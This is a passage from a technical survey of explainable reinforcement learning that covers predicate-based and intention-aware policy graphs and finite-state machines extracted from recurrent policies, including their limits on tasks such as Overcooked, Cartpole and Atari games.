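Each node in the new graphs also shows the number of steps left and the chance of failing if the agent behaves as normal. For example, when the Mountain Car agent is high on the left slope and moving slowly left, it never accelerates, and it has about 47 steps left and a 0% chance of failing. Users can propose a different action in an interactive tool and compare the outcome.

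The failure probabilities require far more data than the graph itself. Liu and colleagues estimate them with a small neural network trained on around 100,000 samples, whereas they build the nodes and arrows from fewer than 500 steps. An error in this second network would put a wrong number in a node even if the rest of the graph were accurate.

The numbers are also harder to interpret when luck plays a part. In blackjack, even perfect play often loses, so every node has a failure probability above zero. Liu and colleagues admit that the explanation isn't clear in this case. A user would have to compare the probabilities for two actions in the same state to learn anything about the choice. The graph's last node, "End of Game", covers both wins and losses, so the arrows leading to it don't show whether the agent won.

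Forcing one action tests only a brief departure from the policy. If a better plan requires several unusual actions in a row, the agent returns to its policy after the first one, so a good alternative can look bad.

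## Building the graph from human-written predicates

CAPS forms its nodes first and uses predicates only to label them. A group of researchers in Barcelona instead starts with predicates written by a person. Each combination of predicate values that occurs in the agent's runs becomes a node, and the arrows come from counting the agent's moves between nodes. This line of work goes back to Hayes and Shah's system for describing robot policies.

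The method works from a record of states and actions, so it works the same way for a neural network, a hand-written program or a person. It doesn't need the value function that APG Gen uses or the activations used to build a SAMDP.

### Counting moves between combinations

Let n(s) be the number of times the agent acts in node s, n(s, a) the number of times it takes action a there, and n(s, a, s′) the number of those times it lands in node s′. The graph then contains two kinds of probability:

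P(a|s) = n(s, a) / n(s) and P(s′|s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

Suppose the user writes the predicates "has item 3" and "has item 4" for the workshop. The unfinished states then form four nodes, and the graph is the exact chain from earlier sections. If the user writes only "has item 4", the unfinished states form two nodes. The agent always makes item 4 if it doesn't have it yet. Once it has item 4, it makes item 3 half of the time and item 1 the other half, so a deterministic agent looks random.

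In 2021, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability*, rebuilt Hayes and Shah's method for Cartpole. They started with ten predicates:

- The pole is falling left or falling right (leaning that way and tipping further).
- The pole is stabilising on the left or on the right (leaning that way but swinging back).
- The pole is standing up (its angle is within 0.0005 of vertical).
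- The cart is moving left or moving right.
- The cart is far left, far right or near the middle, with the limits at −2 and 2.

If no measurement is exactly zero, these predicates allow at most 48 combinations, so four continuous measurements become a graph of at most 48 nodes. The record for each agent covered 2,000 runs of up to 200 steps.

The group then moved on to Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. An agent can move in four directions, stay where it is or interact with whatever is in front of it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe each situation as follows:

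| Predicate | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the agent holds | onion, dish, soup, nothing |
| State of each pot | empty, 1–2 onions, 3 onions, soup ready |
| Next step towards the onions, dishes, pot, soup and delivery area (one predicate each) | four directions, interact, stay |
| What the partner holds | onion, dish, soup, nothing |
| Where the partner is | eight compass directions |

The graph relies heavily on the "next step" predicates. An earlier version of the paper, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), mentions that the environment's own planner calculates them. These predicates keep the graph small, because different squares can share a node if the next steps from them are the same. But they also put the best routes into the description before the agent has acted, and an environment without a planner would need one.

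With one pot, the table allows nearly four million combinations. The record has 1,500 runs of up to 400 steps each, at most 600,000 steps in total, so most combinations never occur in it.

The group's Python library, pgeon, automates these steps. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe it in *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (2024). The library can run an agent in a simulated environment or read a file of recorded moves. It then builds and draws the graph, and can turn it into a surrogate agent that uses the graph to choose its actions. They contrast policy graphs with methods that describe behaviour as a sequence of plans, which suit agents that clearly pursue one goal after another. A policy graph doesn't assume this, so it can also describe agents that have several goals at once or poor judgement.

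### Three questions

Hayes and Shah proposed three questions that a user can answer with such a graph, and both Climent and the pgeon developers kept them. The four-node workshop graph shows how each question works.

**What will you do in this situation?** The algorithm finds the node that matches the situation and returns the agent's most frequent action there. For example, when the agent has only item 4, it makes item 3.

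**When do you do this?** The algorithm lists every node where the action is the most likely one. For "make item 4", it returns the node with neither item and the node with only item 3, so a reader can see that both lack item 4. In a large graph the list can be very long. It also leaves out nodes where the agent takes the action only rarely. If the agent mistakenly makes item 2 one time in ten when it has items 3 and 4, making item 2 is never the most likely action, so the list for "make item 2" is empty.

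To answer "Why didn't you do that?", the algorithm looks for similar nodes in which the agent would usually take the action the user asked about, and returns the predicates that differ. Suppose the user asks why the agent doesn't make item 1 when it has only item 4. The agent does make item 1 when it has items 3 and 4, and that node differs in only one predicate. The algorithm therefore returns the missing item 3 as the reason, which is correct.

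The last algorithm can find differences that are not reasons. For example, if the user adds a predicate for item 2 and allows two differences, the search also finds the node with items 2, 3 and 4. The answer then makes it look as if item 2 might matter, though it doesn't.

Two nodes are similar if they differ in few predicates, with all predicates weighted equally. Climent and colleagues also use similar nodes to answer questions about situations missing from the record. This works well if the differing predicate is irrelevant. But two kitchen situations may differ only in whether the agent holds a dish or soup, and the agent should act differently in each.

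### From desires to intentions

All three answers describe the current situation and the next action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that people rarely explain themselves this way. A cook who puts a pot on the hob explains it by saying they want to make pasta, not that the hob was free. The intention-aware version of the graph adds such goals.

A user first proposes a desire d, which consists of a set of nodes S_d and an action a_d. The agent fulfils the desire by taking that action in one of those nodes. For example, the desire to serve soup consists of all nodes in which the agent holds soup and faces the delivery area, together with the action "interact". The desire is a hypothesis about the agent, which the user then checks against the graph.

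The intention I_d(s) is the probability that an agent in node s will fulfil the desire at some point:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last node of the path)

The sum covers all paths from s to a node in S_d on which the agent hasn't already fulfilled the desire. It is easier to calculate backwards. Outside S_d, a node's intention is the average intention of the nodes that follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Inside S_d, the agent may also fulfil the desire immediately:

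I_d(s) = P(a_d|s) + Σ P(s′, a|s) · I_d(s′), summing over all s′ and all a ≠ a_d

A commitment threshold C, between 0 and 1, decides when to ascribe an intention to the agent. If I_d(s) ≥ C, the user says that the agent intends d in node s, and otherwise the user ignores the value. Two measures then describe the result, where P(s) is the share of recorded steps that the agent spends in node s:

- Interpretability is the share of steps with an ascribed intention, Σ P(s) over all nodes with I_d(s) ≥ C.
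- Reliability is the average intention in those nodes, Σ I_d(s) · P(s) / Σ P(s).

Suppose the workshop agent starts each run with nothing and makes its one-in-ten mistake only in state 0011. The user writes predicates for items 2, 3 and 4, and proposes that the agent wants to finish without wasting materials. The desire is then to make item 1 when it has items 3 and 4 but not item 2. The agent does this with probability 0.9 in 0011. If it makes item 2 instead, it can never get rid of that item, so it can no longer fulfil the desire. The intention is therefore 0.9 in 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011, and 0 in the four states with item 2.

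An average run has 4.4 steps, four without item 2 and 0.4 with it. At C = 0.5, interpretability is 4/4.4, or about 91%, and reliability is 90%. At C = 0.95, the agent has no intention. The opposite desire, to waste the materials by making item 2 in 0011, has an intention of 0.1 in the same four states. A user who set C to 0.1 would attribute both intentions to the agent at the same time.

### What, why and how

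With intentions in the graph, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues can answer three more questions. "What do you intend to do?" returns all intentions that reach the threshold. "Why do you take this action?" returns the intentions that the action increases. "How do you plan to do it?" returns a sequence of actions and predicate changes that ends with the desire fulfilled.

They give an example from a cramped kitchen, with an agent trained to work with a partner that imitates human players. The agent holds a dish and stands in front of a pot of finished soup, with the partner to the southwest. The intention to serve is 0.505, just above their threshold of 0.5. The reason given for interacting with the pot is that it raises this intention by 0.08 on average. The plan is to pick up the soup, go right, go down and deliver it, and the intention rises to 0.82, 0.89 and then 1.

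The plan makes the agent look more likely to serve than it is, because the algorithm always chooses the next node with the highest intention and so always shows a route that succeeds. The agent actually gives up on serving 49.5% of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that the partner may be about to fetch a dish, and that the partner stops cooking if it has a dish but no soup to put in it, so the agent often lets the partner serve instead. A second version of the algorithm would show this, because it samples routes at random and marks each as a success or a failure.

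The answer to "why" can leave out a necessary action because it depends on an expected increase in intention. Outside S_d, a node's intention is already the average over the agent's own actions, so one action can raise it only if another lowers it. If the agent always takes the same action at a node, the expected increase is zero. In the workshop, the agent always makes item 3 in 0001, and the intention to finish without waste is 0.9 both before and after, although the agent could not finish without this step.

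When an action isn't expected to increase the intention, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat it as a possible gamble and calculate the probability that the intention rises or stays the same. For making item 3 this probability is 1, so the algorithm finds a link to the desire, but "gamble" is a poor description of a certain and necessary step. It would be more informative to compare the action with what would happen if the agent did something else, but the graph lacks the data for this if the agent never did anything else in that state.

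### How often the agents had an intention

The 2024 version of the paper tests three desires in Overcooked: putting the first onion in an empty pot, adding another onion, and serving soup. The results below are for C = 0.5, without the predicates about the partner.

| Agent | Steps with an ascribed intention | Average probability of fulfilling it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with access to the pots, in a divided kitchen | 77% | 91% |
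| Agents that mostly serve soup, in a cramped kitchen | about 15% | very high |
| Agent that acts at random, in the cramped kitchen | under 0.1% | high |

The graphs also showed a division of labour in the cramped kitchen, where one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served. In the divided kitchen, the partners on the left had no intentions because they couldn't reach the pots or the delivery area. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires for them, such as putting an onion on the counter for the other agent.

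Reliability means little by itself, as the random agent shows. In a few states, random moves are likely to fulfil a desire eventually, and the measure counts only those states. It also can't fall below C, because it averages values that are all at least C. The probabilities come from the graph rather than from new runs, so any error in the graph also affects the measure.

Interpretability depends on which desires the user proposes. If S_d includes every node and a_d is "interact", nearly every agent, even one that acts at random, has an intention close to 1 nearly all the time. Both measures would then be almost perfect, but the explanation would be worthless. Only the user can rule this out, by judging whether a desire is worth having.

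Adding a desire can make an agent's behaviour more interpretable but lower the combined reliability score, which uses the highest intention in each node. Suppose an agent has an intention of 0.9 in half of its steps and none in the rest. If a new desire has an intention of 0.5 in the other half, interpretability rises from 50% to 100%, but reliability falls from 90% to 70%. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that adding desires does not affect reliability, which is true only for each existing desire taken separately.

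### From "likely to" to "intends to"

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues base their definition of intention on the idea that an agent intends something if it can achieve it and commits to doing so. They argue that the transition probabilities capture the agent's ability and the action probabilities capture its commitment. They warn that ascribing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, since some agents may not have any, but defend the practice because people find it useful.

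Several cases suggest that a high probability isn't enough for an intention. Suppose the workshop agent made its mistake six times in ten. The intention to waste its materials would be 0.6, so at C = 0.5 the user would say the agent intends to waste them. Side effects are also a problem. An agent that serves soup has to empty the pot first, so emptying the pot is at least as likely as serving, and the probabilities don't show which of the two the agent is trying to do.

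An agent can also intend an outcome it is unlikely to reach. The 2024 paper gives the example of people who enter a lottery to win money. Their chance of winning is so low that it would fall below any reasonable threshold for ascribing that intention. In the divided kitchen, one agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions. The graph showed no intention during these periods because the agent couldn't cook without onions, but most observers would say a cook waiting for onions still intends to cook.

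I_d(s) therefore depends on both what the agent tends to do and what its surroundings allow. One way to separate the two is to change the surroundings. If someone blocks the usual route to the delivery area and the agent finds another, that is evidence that it is pursuing delivery. If it keeps walking into the obstacle, it probably just learned a sequence of moves. A graph built from observation alone can't distinguish these explanations. As future work, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest experiments that deliberately try unusual actions.

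Until then, "the agent will serve soup with a probability of about 50%" is a safer reading than "the agent intends to serve soup". It is just as useful for predicting the agent, and the calculation supports it if the graph is accurate.

### Other summaries built from symbols

*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) explains agents that control mobile networks, some of which also receive forecasts of network conditions. It converts each measurement into a symbol with up to three parts that show whether the measurement has just changed, how high it is compared with past values, and where the forecast is heading. For example, if throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second, the 27.6% increase exceeds the 5% threshold for a change. The new value is at the 72nd percentile, which counts as "high", and the forecast points down, so the symbol is "increased, high, dropping".

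SIA then builds two kinds of graph. The first has symbols as nodes and the agent's actions as arrows, and each measurement gets a separate graph of at most 45 nodes. The second, which Jabbari and colleagues call a policy graph, has actions as nodes and shows how the agent switches between them. In video streaming, each node is a bitrate. An agent without forecasts spent 43% of its time at 750 kilobits per second, while one with forecasts spent more than 58% at 1,200. The policy graph doesn't show the situations in which the agent changes bitrate.

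Separate graphs for each measurement can also miss combinations, such as the key and lock colours that together determine whether the robot swaps its key.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) mentions landmarks, which come from research on automated planning, as another basis for policy summaries. A landmark is a fact that has to become true on every route to the goal. For a workshop agent that starts with nothing, the landmarks are having item 4, having item 3, having both at once and having item 1, in that order. Connecting them with arrows gives a short graph. Having item 2 isn't a landmark, so the graph leaves out the agent's occasional mistake. Recorded runs show only the routes the agent took, so establishing that a fact is a landmark requires a model of the environment.

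Veronese and colleagues learn rules instead of a graph. Their method, inductive logic programming, takes user-defined predicates and examples of what the agent did, and searches for logical rules that fit the examples. In the workshop, one such rule would be "make item 3 if you have item 4 and lack item 3". Like a decision tree, the rules don't show which states the actions lead to.

They also propose four measures for such rules. Activation rate measures how well the rules match the agent's behaviour, and feature coverage measures how much each feature contributes to its decisions. Syntactic distance compares the wording of two sets of rules, and semantic distance compares their meaning. These distances can show how a policy changes during training or whether two agents are learning to behave alike.

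| Method | Nodes | Arrows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate policy graph | combinations of predicates | actions and moves, with probabilities | predicates and recorded runs |
| Intention-aware policy graph | the same | the same | also desires and a threshold |
| SIA, one graph per measurement | symbols for one measurement | actions | measurements, rewards, categories, and forecasts if the agent uses them |
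| SIA, action graph | actions | switches between actions | recorded actions |
| Landmark graph | facts | order in which they become true | a goal and a model of the environment |
| Inductive logic programming | none (rules) | none | predicates and examples of decisions |

### What the predicates leave out

The main objection to all the methods that start from predicates is that whoever writes the predicates decides what a reader can see. If a predicate is missing, these methods merge the nodes it would have separated, and the graph no longer shows how they differ, whereas in CAPS a missing predicate only makes a label worse.

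Climent and colleagues ran into this problem in Cartpole. A surrogate agent that acted on the graph with ten predicates often let the pole fall, although the answers to the three questions had seemed reasonable. They concluded that the original agent had learned to keep the pole leaning but stable while the cart moved, which none of the predicates could express. After they added two predicates for a pole that is "stuck" on the left or right, the surrogates succeeded about as often as the original agents.

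The published definitions don't fully support this explanation. Any pole that leans and swings counts as falling or stabilising, so a pole can be "stuck" only if its angular velocity is exactly zero, which almost never happens. The code presumably treats small velocities as zero. Even so, the case shows that plausible answers are weak evidence that the predicates are complete.

Statistics about the graph can also favour the wrong predicates. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an agent at a traffic light that gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it chooses at random between left, right and down. A predicate that separates green from the other colours captures the decision that matters. A predicate that separates red merges green, which is rare, with yellow, so the graph shows an agent that occasionally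 goes up for no apparent reason. Yet the researchers calculate that the average uncertainty about the agent's next action is lower with the second predicate (0.71 compared with 0.89), because the random choices on red are much more common than green lights.

They address this by revising the graph repeatedly. They plot the agent's intentions over a run and look for stretches where it has no intention, or has a strong intention that it doesn't fulfil. In one run in the divided kitchen, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots contained soup, but the partner kept passing onions when the agent needed a dish. Later in the same run, the agent held soup but kept trying to interact with an onion on the counter, a situation that was missing from the graph. A person used the plot to find these stretches, then examined the states to work out what had happened.

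Revising the predicates is easy if the user keeps the original record, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend, because the user can then rebuild the graph without retraining the agent or running it again. Finding suitable predicates is much harder for agents that receive images, and they acknowledge that this is still an open problem. SIA avoids part of the work by calculating its categories from past data, but someone still chooses how many there are. Jabbari and colleagues found that fewer than three categories gave overly generic results, while with more than seven it took longer to collect enough data for the graphs.

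The objection also applies, less directly, to APG Gen's features and the SAMDP's activations. The Atari researchers found the tunnel-digging strategy in Breakout without first writing a predicate for tunnels. In a graph built from predicates, such a surprise appears at best as a node with unexplained randomness or a stretch without intentions. The surprise may not appear at all if the agent's behaviour happens to fit a desire the user already had in mind.

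A more direct check would test whether the original state helps predict the agent's action within a node. In the two-node workshop graph, this test would show that the agent's choice depends on item 3, the missing predicate. The test can't detect the influence of anything that wasn't recorded.

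## Policies with memory: reducing a recurrent network to a finite-state machine

An agent with memory can act on things that are no longer in view. Suppose an agent operates a gate on a conveyor belt, next to a lamp that occasionally flashes red or blue. The agent has to hold the gate left after a red flash and right after a blue one, until the other colour flashes. If both colours are equally common, a graph built from observations has a "lamp off" node in which the agent holds the gate left half the time and right the other half. The agent looks random, although it always follows the last flash. Adding predicates about the current observation can't fix this, because the observation is the same whichever colour flashed last.

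An environment like this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent's observation doesn't determine the state. Here the state includes the colour of the last flash. A summary has to group the agent's memories as well as its observations.

### Recurrent policies and Moore machines

Agents for such tasks often use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from one step to the next. At step t, the network condenses the observation into features fₜ, updates its hidden state and chooses an action from it:

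hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, fₜ) and aₜ = π(hₜ)

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained Atari agents whose hidden state was a list of 32 decimal numbers. They suspected that such numbers often stand for a few discrete facts, such as "the last flash was red". To expose these facts, they converted the policy into a Moore machine, which has a finite number of states and observation symbols. Each state has one action, and a table gives the next state for every state and symbol.

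The conversion takes five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and features. For the Atari games, the agent acted at random 30% of the time during part of each run, to make the record more varied.
2. Train two bottleneck networks, one on the hidden states and one on the features. Each compresses its input into a short code, whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1, and reconstructs the input from that code.
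3. Insert both bottleneck networks into the policy, so that its memory and features have to pass through the codes.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the new policy to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run the new policy, record which memory code follows which for each observation code, and merge equivalent states.

Koul and colleagues make the codes trainable in two ways. First, they replace the usual activation function, tanh, which is so steep around zero that units rarely settle there. Their replacement, 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), has a slope of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 at zero. Second, because the slope of rounding to −1, 0 or 1 is zero almost everywhere, they calculate the training updates as if rounding left its input unchanged.

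A code of 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but a policy visits very few of them, and the Pong policy visited fewer than 400.

### The gate agent by hand

Suppose the gate agent's memory code has two units. The first is −1 if the last flash was red and 1 if it was blue. The second is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The recorded transitions then give this machine:

| State | Code | Action | Next if red | Next if blue | Next if off |
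|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, red now | (−1, 1) | left | A | C | B |
| B, red earlier | (−1, 0) | left | A | C | B |
| C, blue now | (1, 1) | right | A | C | D |
| D, blue earlier | (1, 0) | right | A | C | D |

To merge states, we can group them by action and run Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm, checking each symbol separately. States A and B both stay in the "left" group after red or off and move to the "right" group after blue. C and D also match each other, so neither group splits and the merged machine has two states. The agent holds the gate left until it sees blue, then right until it sees red.

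No correct machine can be smaller, because the agent has to act differently in the dark after red than after blue. *ALER* (2026) uses a general version of this argument, based on a graph in which a line connects any two histories that require different memory values. The agent needs at least as many memory values as the fewest colours that can colour the histories without giving two connected histories the same colour.

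### How far the machines shrank

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with known answers. In Mode Counter, the agent has to identify which of four hidden modes is active at each step. It can identify the mode from the current observation in Amnesia, but has to count steps in Blind because the observations contain no information about the mode. In Tracker, it has to use both the observations and the step count. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of code lengths.

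| Task | States before merging | States after | Original score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Blind | 12–13 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10, once 50 | 100% | 100%, once 98% |
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 773 | 377–423 |
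| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

(The table leaves out one Blind result, which lists 5 states before merging and 10 after. Merging can't add states, so this is probably a misprint.)

Small errors in the codes can prevent most of the merging. The 50-state Tracker machine, which used the shortest codes, was 98% accurate. In another test, networks had to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. Merging reduced the machine from 316 states to four when the code had 16 units, but only from 192 to 115 when it had eight, and the eight-unit machine was 96% accurate. This is probably because one wrong transition keeps two otherwise equivalent states from merging, which then keeps the states that lead to them from merging too.

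In Breakout, the machine lost points because it didn't press the fire button after clearing the first board. The player has to press it to continue, so the machine ran out of time. The bottleneck networks had reconstructed such rare moments poorly.

The merged machines also suggested how each agent used its memory. In Pong, each observation symbol always leads to the same next state, regardless of the current state, so the machine needs no memory. Its three states are the three available actions. The Freeway and Bowling machines have only one observation symbol, so their actions don't depend on the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say isn't obvious from watching it play.

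### What merging hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines very hard to interpret. Merging preserves the machine's recorded behaviour without regard to what its states mean to a person. In MsPacman, they show four frames that lead out of the same merged state. In one, a ghost is right next to Pacman, in another no ghost is a threat, and the other two come from opposite ends of the game.

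A maze task in *ALER* shows that even a perfect machine can merge histories that mean different things. A cue indicates which way to turn, and later symbols can reverse it. In most versions of the task, the smallest machine stores only the resulting direction, so "left, not reversed" and "right, reversed" share a state. If a symbol can also cancel the reversal, the agent may need the original cue again, so the machine has to store both the cue and whether it is reversed.

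Merging can make a fixed sequence look like a series of decisions. Suppose an agent always sees frames x, y and z in that order and responds with up, up and down. The original machine is a chain of states with no branches. Merging the two "up" states creates a state from which y leads back to "up" and z leads to "down", so the agent seems to choose its action based on the frame. The merge is consistent with the recorded data because z never directly follows x. In Boxing, Danesh and colleagues had a machine with 1,274 states and no decision points (states from which different observations lead to different next states). After merging, it had 19 states, all decision points.

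This also casts doubt on the claim that the Pong agent doesn't use memory. One of Koul and colleagues' unmerged Pong machines had 380 states and 374 observation symbols, which suggests that nearly every symbol occurred at only one point in the sequence. The agent could equally well be reacting to each frame without memory or playing a memorised sequence while ignoring the frames.

### Keeping the decision points

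Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unmerged machine and simplify only the drawing, keeping the decision points. They replace an unbranched chain of states with one arrow that shows the chain's length, and unroll loops the agent goes through only once. They also combine parallel arrows between the same two states, and shorten the parts at the start and end of a game where actions have no effect.

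They then use two tools to study each decision point. Differential attention compares two observations that lead to different branches and divides the difference between their codes among the pixels. Functional pruning removes the least-used branch, sends the agent down the most-used one instead, and keeps the change if the score falls by no more than a set amount.

In Pong, the graph had one decision point, where the agent chose among three loops once per round. The two frames compared there were almost identical. The ball starts in slightly different positions in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate loop for each. Pruning left one loop, and the score stayed at 21.

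The table shows one machine for each task, with the number of decision points in brackets.

| Task | Unmerged | Pruned | Merged | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 (2) | 271 (0) | 4 (4) | 21, 21, 21 |
| MsPacman | 895 (34) | 776 (0) | 9 (9) | 3,060, 3,080, 3,060 |
| CartPole | 7 (6) | 4 (2) | 3 (2) | 500, 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 (9) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | −77.1, −80.7, −80 |
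| Lunar Lander | 1,389 (249) | 1,321 (230) | 19 (19) | 204.9, 197.3, 147 |

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. This was also true of agents trained by a newer algorithm, R2D2, even though one of them scored over 380,000 in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original agent. In MsPacman, the attention maps highlighted places that showed whether Pacman or a ghost was present. Removing those decision points did no harm, although a viewer would probably conclude from the maps that the agent was avoiding ghosts.

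These games were deterministic, so a sequence of actions that works once always works. Danesh and colleagues point out that a network still doesn't have to learn a fixed sequence, and the original agents did respond to the screen. Pruning shows that the agents didn't need those responses to achieve their scores in an unchanging game. But pruning also changes the agent, so a pruned machine no longer accurately summarizes the original agent's behavior.

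The pruned machines were most readable for simple control tasks with random elements. In CartPole, the agent pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the velocity and angle meet the condition for switching back. Acrobot has two hanging links with a motor at the joint between them. The agent reverses the motor whenever the current swing can't carry the links any higher.

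Lunar Lander remained too complicated to describe briefly. Its merged machine has only 19 states but scores much lower. Merging is supposed to preserve behaviour, so the new machine presumably encountered combinations of states and observations that weren't in the record. In preliminary tests on Atari games with randomness, different runs mostly visited different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either the codes are inadequate or the agents store many separate sequences and follow whichever is closest.

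### Small machines that are still unreadable

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that these machines can reveal cycles in a policy, but that their codes are hard to interpret. The smallest Pong machine, for example, has three states and ten observation symbols. A reader can see that a certain symbol makes the agent move up, but not which screens produce that symbol, so the machine is hard to understand even with so few states. Koul and colleagues left the meaning of the codes to future work.

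CartPole is easier because its observations are four named measurements, so one can plot them at each decision point and look for a threshold. For images, someone would have to describe what the screens assigned to each code have in common, for example with human-written predicates. If a code covers unrelated screens, no short description will describe them all.

### From reading machines to verifying them

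Recent work on extracting finite-state machines from recurrent agents focuses more on proving properties of the machines. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) criticise Koul and colleagues' codes because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with their length, the memory can't change at random, and the treatment of rounding biases the training updates. Their own network has one unit per memory state, so the user can set the maximum number of states in advance. They also test Alergia, an older algorithm that arranges recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose futures don't differ significantly. This tolerates random variation in the record better than exact merging.

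With a full model of the environment, researchers can calculate the extracted machine's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. In a task with 117,000 environment states, the original network scored about −12.56 and a machine with three memory states scored −12.71. The machines did less well on some tasks that require one policy to work in many versions of an environment. In one of these tasks, the gap between network and machine grew as the network improved, but it disappeared when the researchers let the extracted model use continuous memory.

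Such a machine can be unreadable even with only three memory states, because the action depends on both the memory state and the observation. One of the environments has about 158,000 observations, so the full machine would need up to 474,000 rules.

The guarantees also apply only to the extracted machine. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts machines by grouping nearby hidden states or by training the network towards definite transitions, and it states that its proofs carry over to the original network only under additional conditions.

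Some robotics researchers build discrete memory into the policy from the start. *Remember what you did?* (2026) does so because continuous memory made its robots generalise worse, not to make the policy easier to read.

An accurate machine may also lack states that the task requires. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer hidden finite-state machines and tested whether their networks encoded the machine's current state. He focused on machines in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. This includes a machine that tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd, but not the gate machine, where red always leads to "left". For 86 of 103 such machines, the agent's network failed the test, and the agent usually earned poor rewards too. Koul and colleagues recovered the correct machines for Mode Counter from networks that had learned by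 imitating an optimal policy, so their results don't show that agents trained on rewards will learn the right states.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need a different approach because they have no hidden state updated step by step. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses the activations just before the output in place of a hidden state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) describes the extracted transitions as a simulation rather than a true picture of how the transformer works. Neither paper studies agents, only networks that process strings of symbols.

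*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests when such a machine is justified. X trained small transformers to predict symbols produced by a process with four hidden states, grouped their activations into four clusters, and measured how far the transition probabilities between clusters were from the true ones (0 is a perfect match). When the symbols clearly revealed the hidden state, the error was 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled clusters. The error for an untrained transformer was 0.120, so the input alone can produce a convincing machine. When the symbols revealed less, training lowered the error from 0.271 to 0.221. When they revealed very little, the error was 0.360, about the same as for shuffled clusters, although the trained transformers still predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible.

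## How large a summary is and who sets its size

The size of a policy graph includes the number of nodes, the number of arrows and the length of the labels. Most papers report only the number of nodes, which can be misleading. In the workshop, the three-node graph and the four-node graph both have four arrows, not counting the loop at the end node. The four-node graph is easier to follow because each of its nodes has only one way out.

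A graph with n nodes can have up to n² arrows, including those that lead back to the same node. If each arrow also carries an action, as in CAPS, the limit is n² times the number of actions, or 300 arrows for ten nodes and three actions. Labels also add to the size of a summary. The three CAPS labels for Cartpole contain 65 words when written out in full, so ten labels of similar length would contain more than 200 words.

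*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) summarises each run of a team of agents as a Hasse diagram, a drawing of which tasks come before others, and counts both its nodes and its arrows. In a test with nine agents, the diagrams averaged 8 nodes and 7.88 arrows, compared with 534 nodes and 525 arrows for graphs adapted from CAPS. However, each diagram covers one run, while the CAPS-style graphs show every agent's task sequences over 100 runs. Drawing all 100 diagrams would take 800 nodes, though some may be repeats. The CAPS-style graphs have nine more nodes than arrows, as nine separate trees would. They apparently give each sequence its own branch and never merge routes that meet again, which would explain much of their size.

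Comparing graphs with decision trees is even harder. SIA's graphs have at most 45 nodes per measurement, one for each combination of three kinds of change, five levels and three forecast trends. Jabbari and colleagues contrast SIA with Metis, an earlier method that explains network-control agents with decision trees of 3,200 to 5,000 nodes. But an agent with six measurements can have 270 nodes across its SIA graphs, and the total stays that small only because SIA keeps the measurements separate. A single graph of all six could have 45⁶ nodes, or about 8.3 billion.

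The trees are also easier to read than their node counts suggest. To look up one decision in a balanced tree with 5,000 nodes, a reader follows a single path and answers only 11 or 12 questions. The full count matters to someone who wants an overview of the policy.

### Up to a billion states

Topin and Veloso tested whether their graphs stay small as the environment grows. They generated worlds like the workshop with 5 to 30 items (32 to 1,073,741,824 states), 100 for each size, and counted the nodes in the resulting graphs. The number of states doubles with each added item, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They plot the counts without listing them. The graph they draw for a world with eight items and 128 unfinished states includes a node numbered 16, so it probably has at least about 16 nodes.

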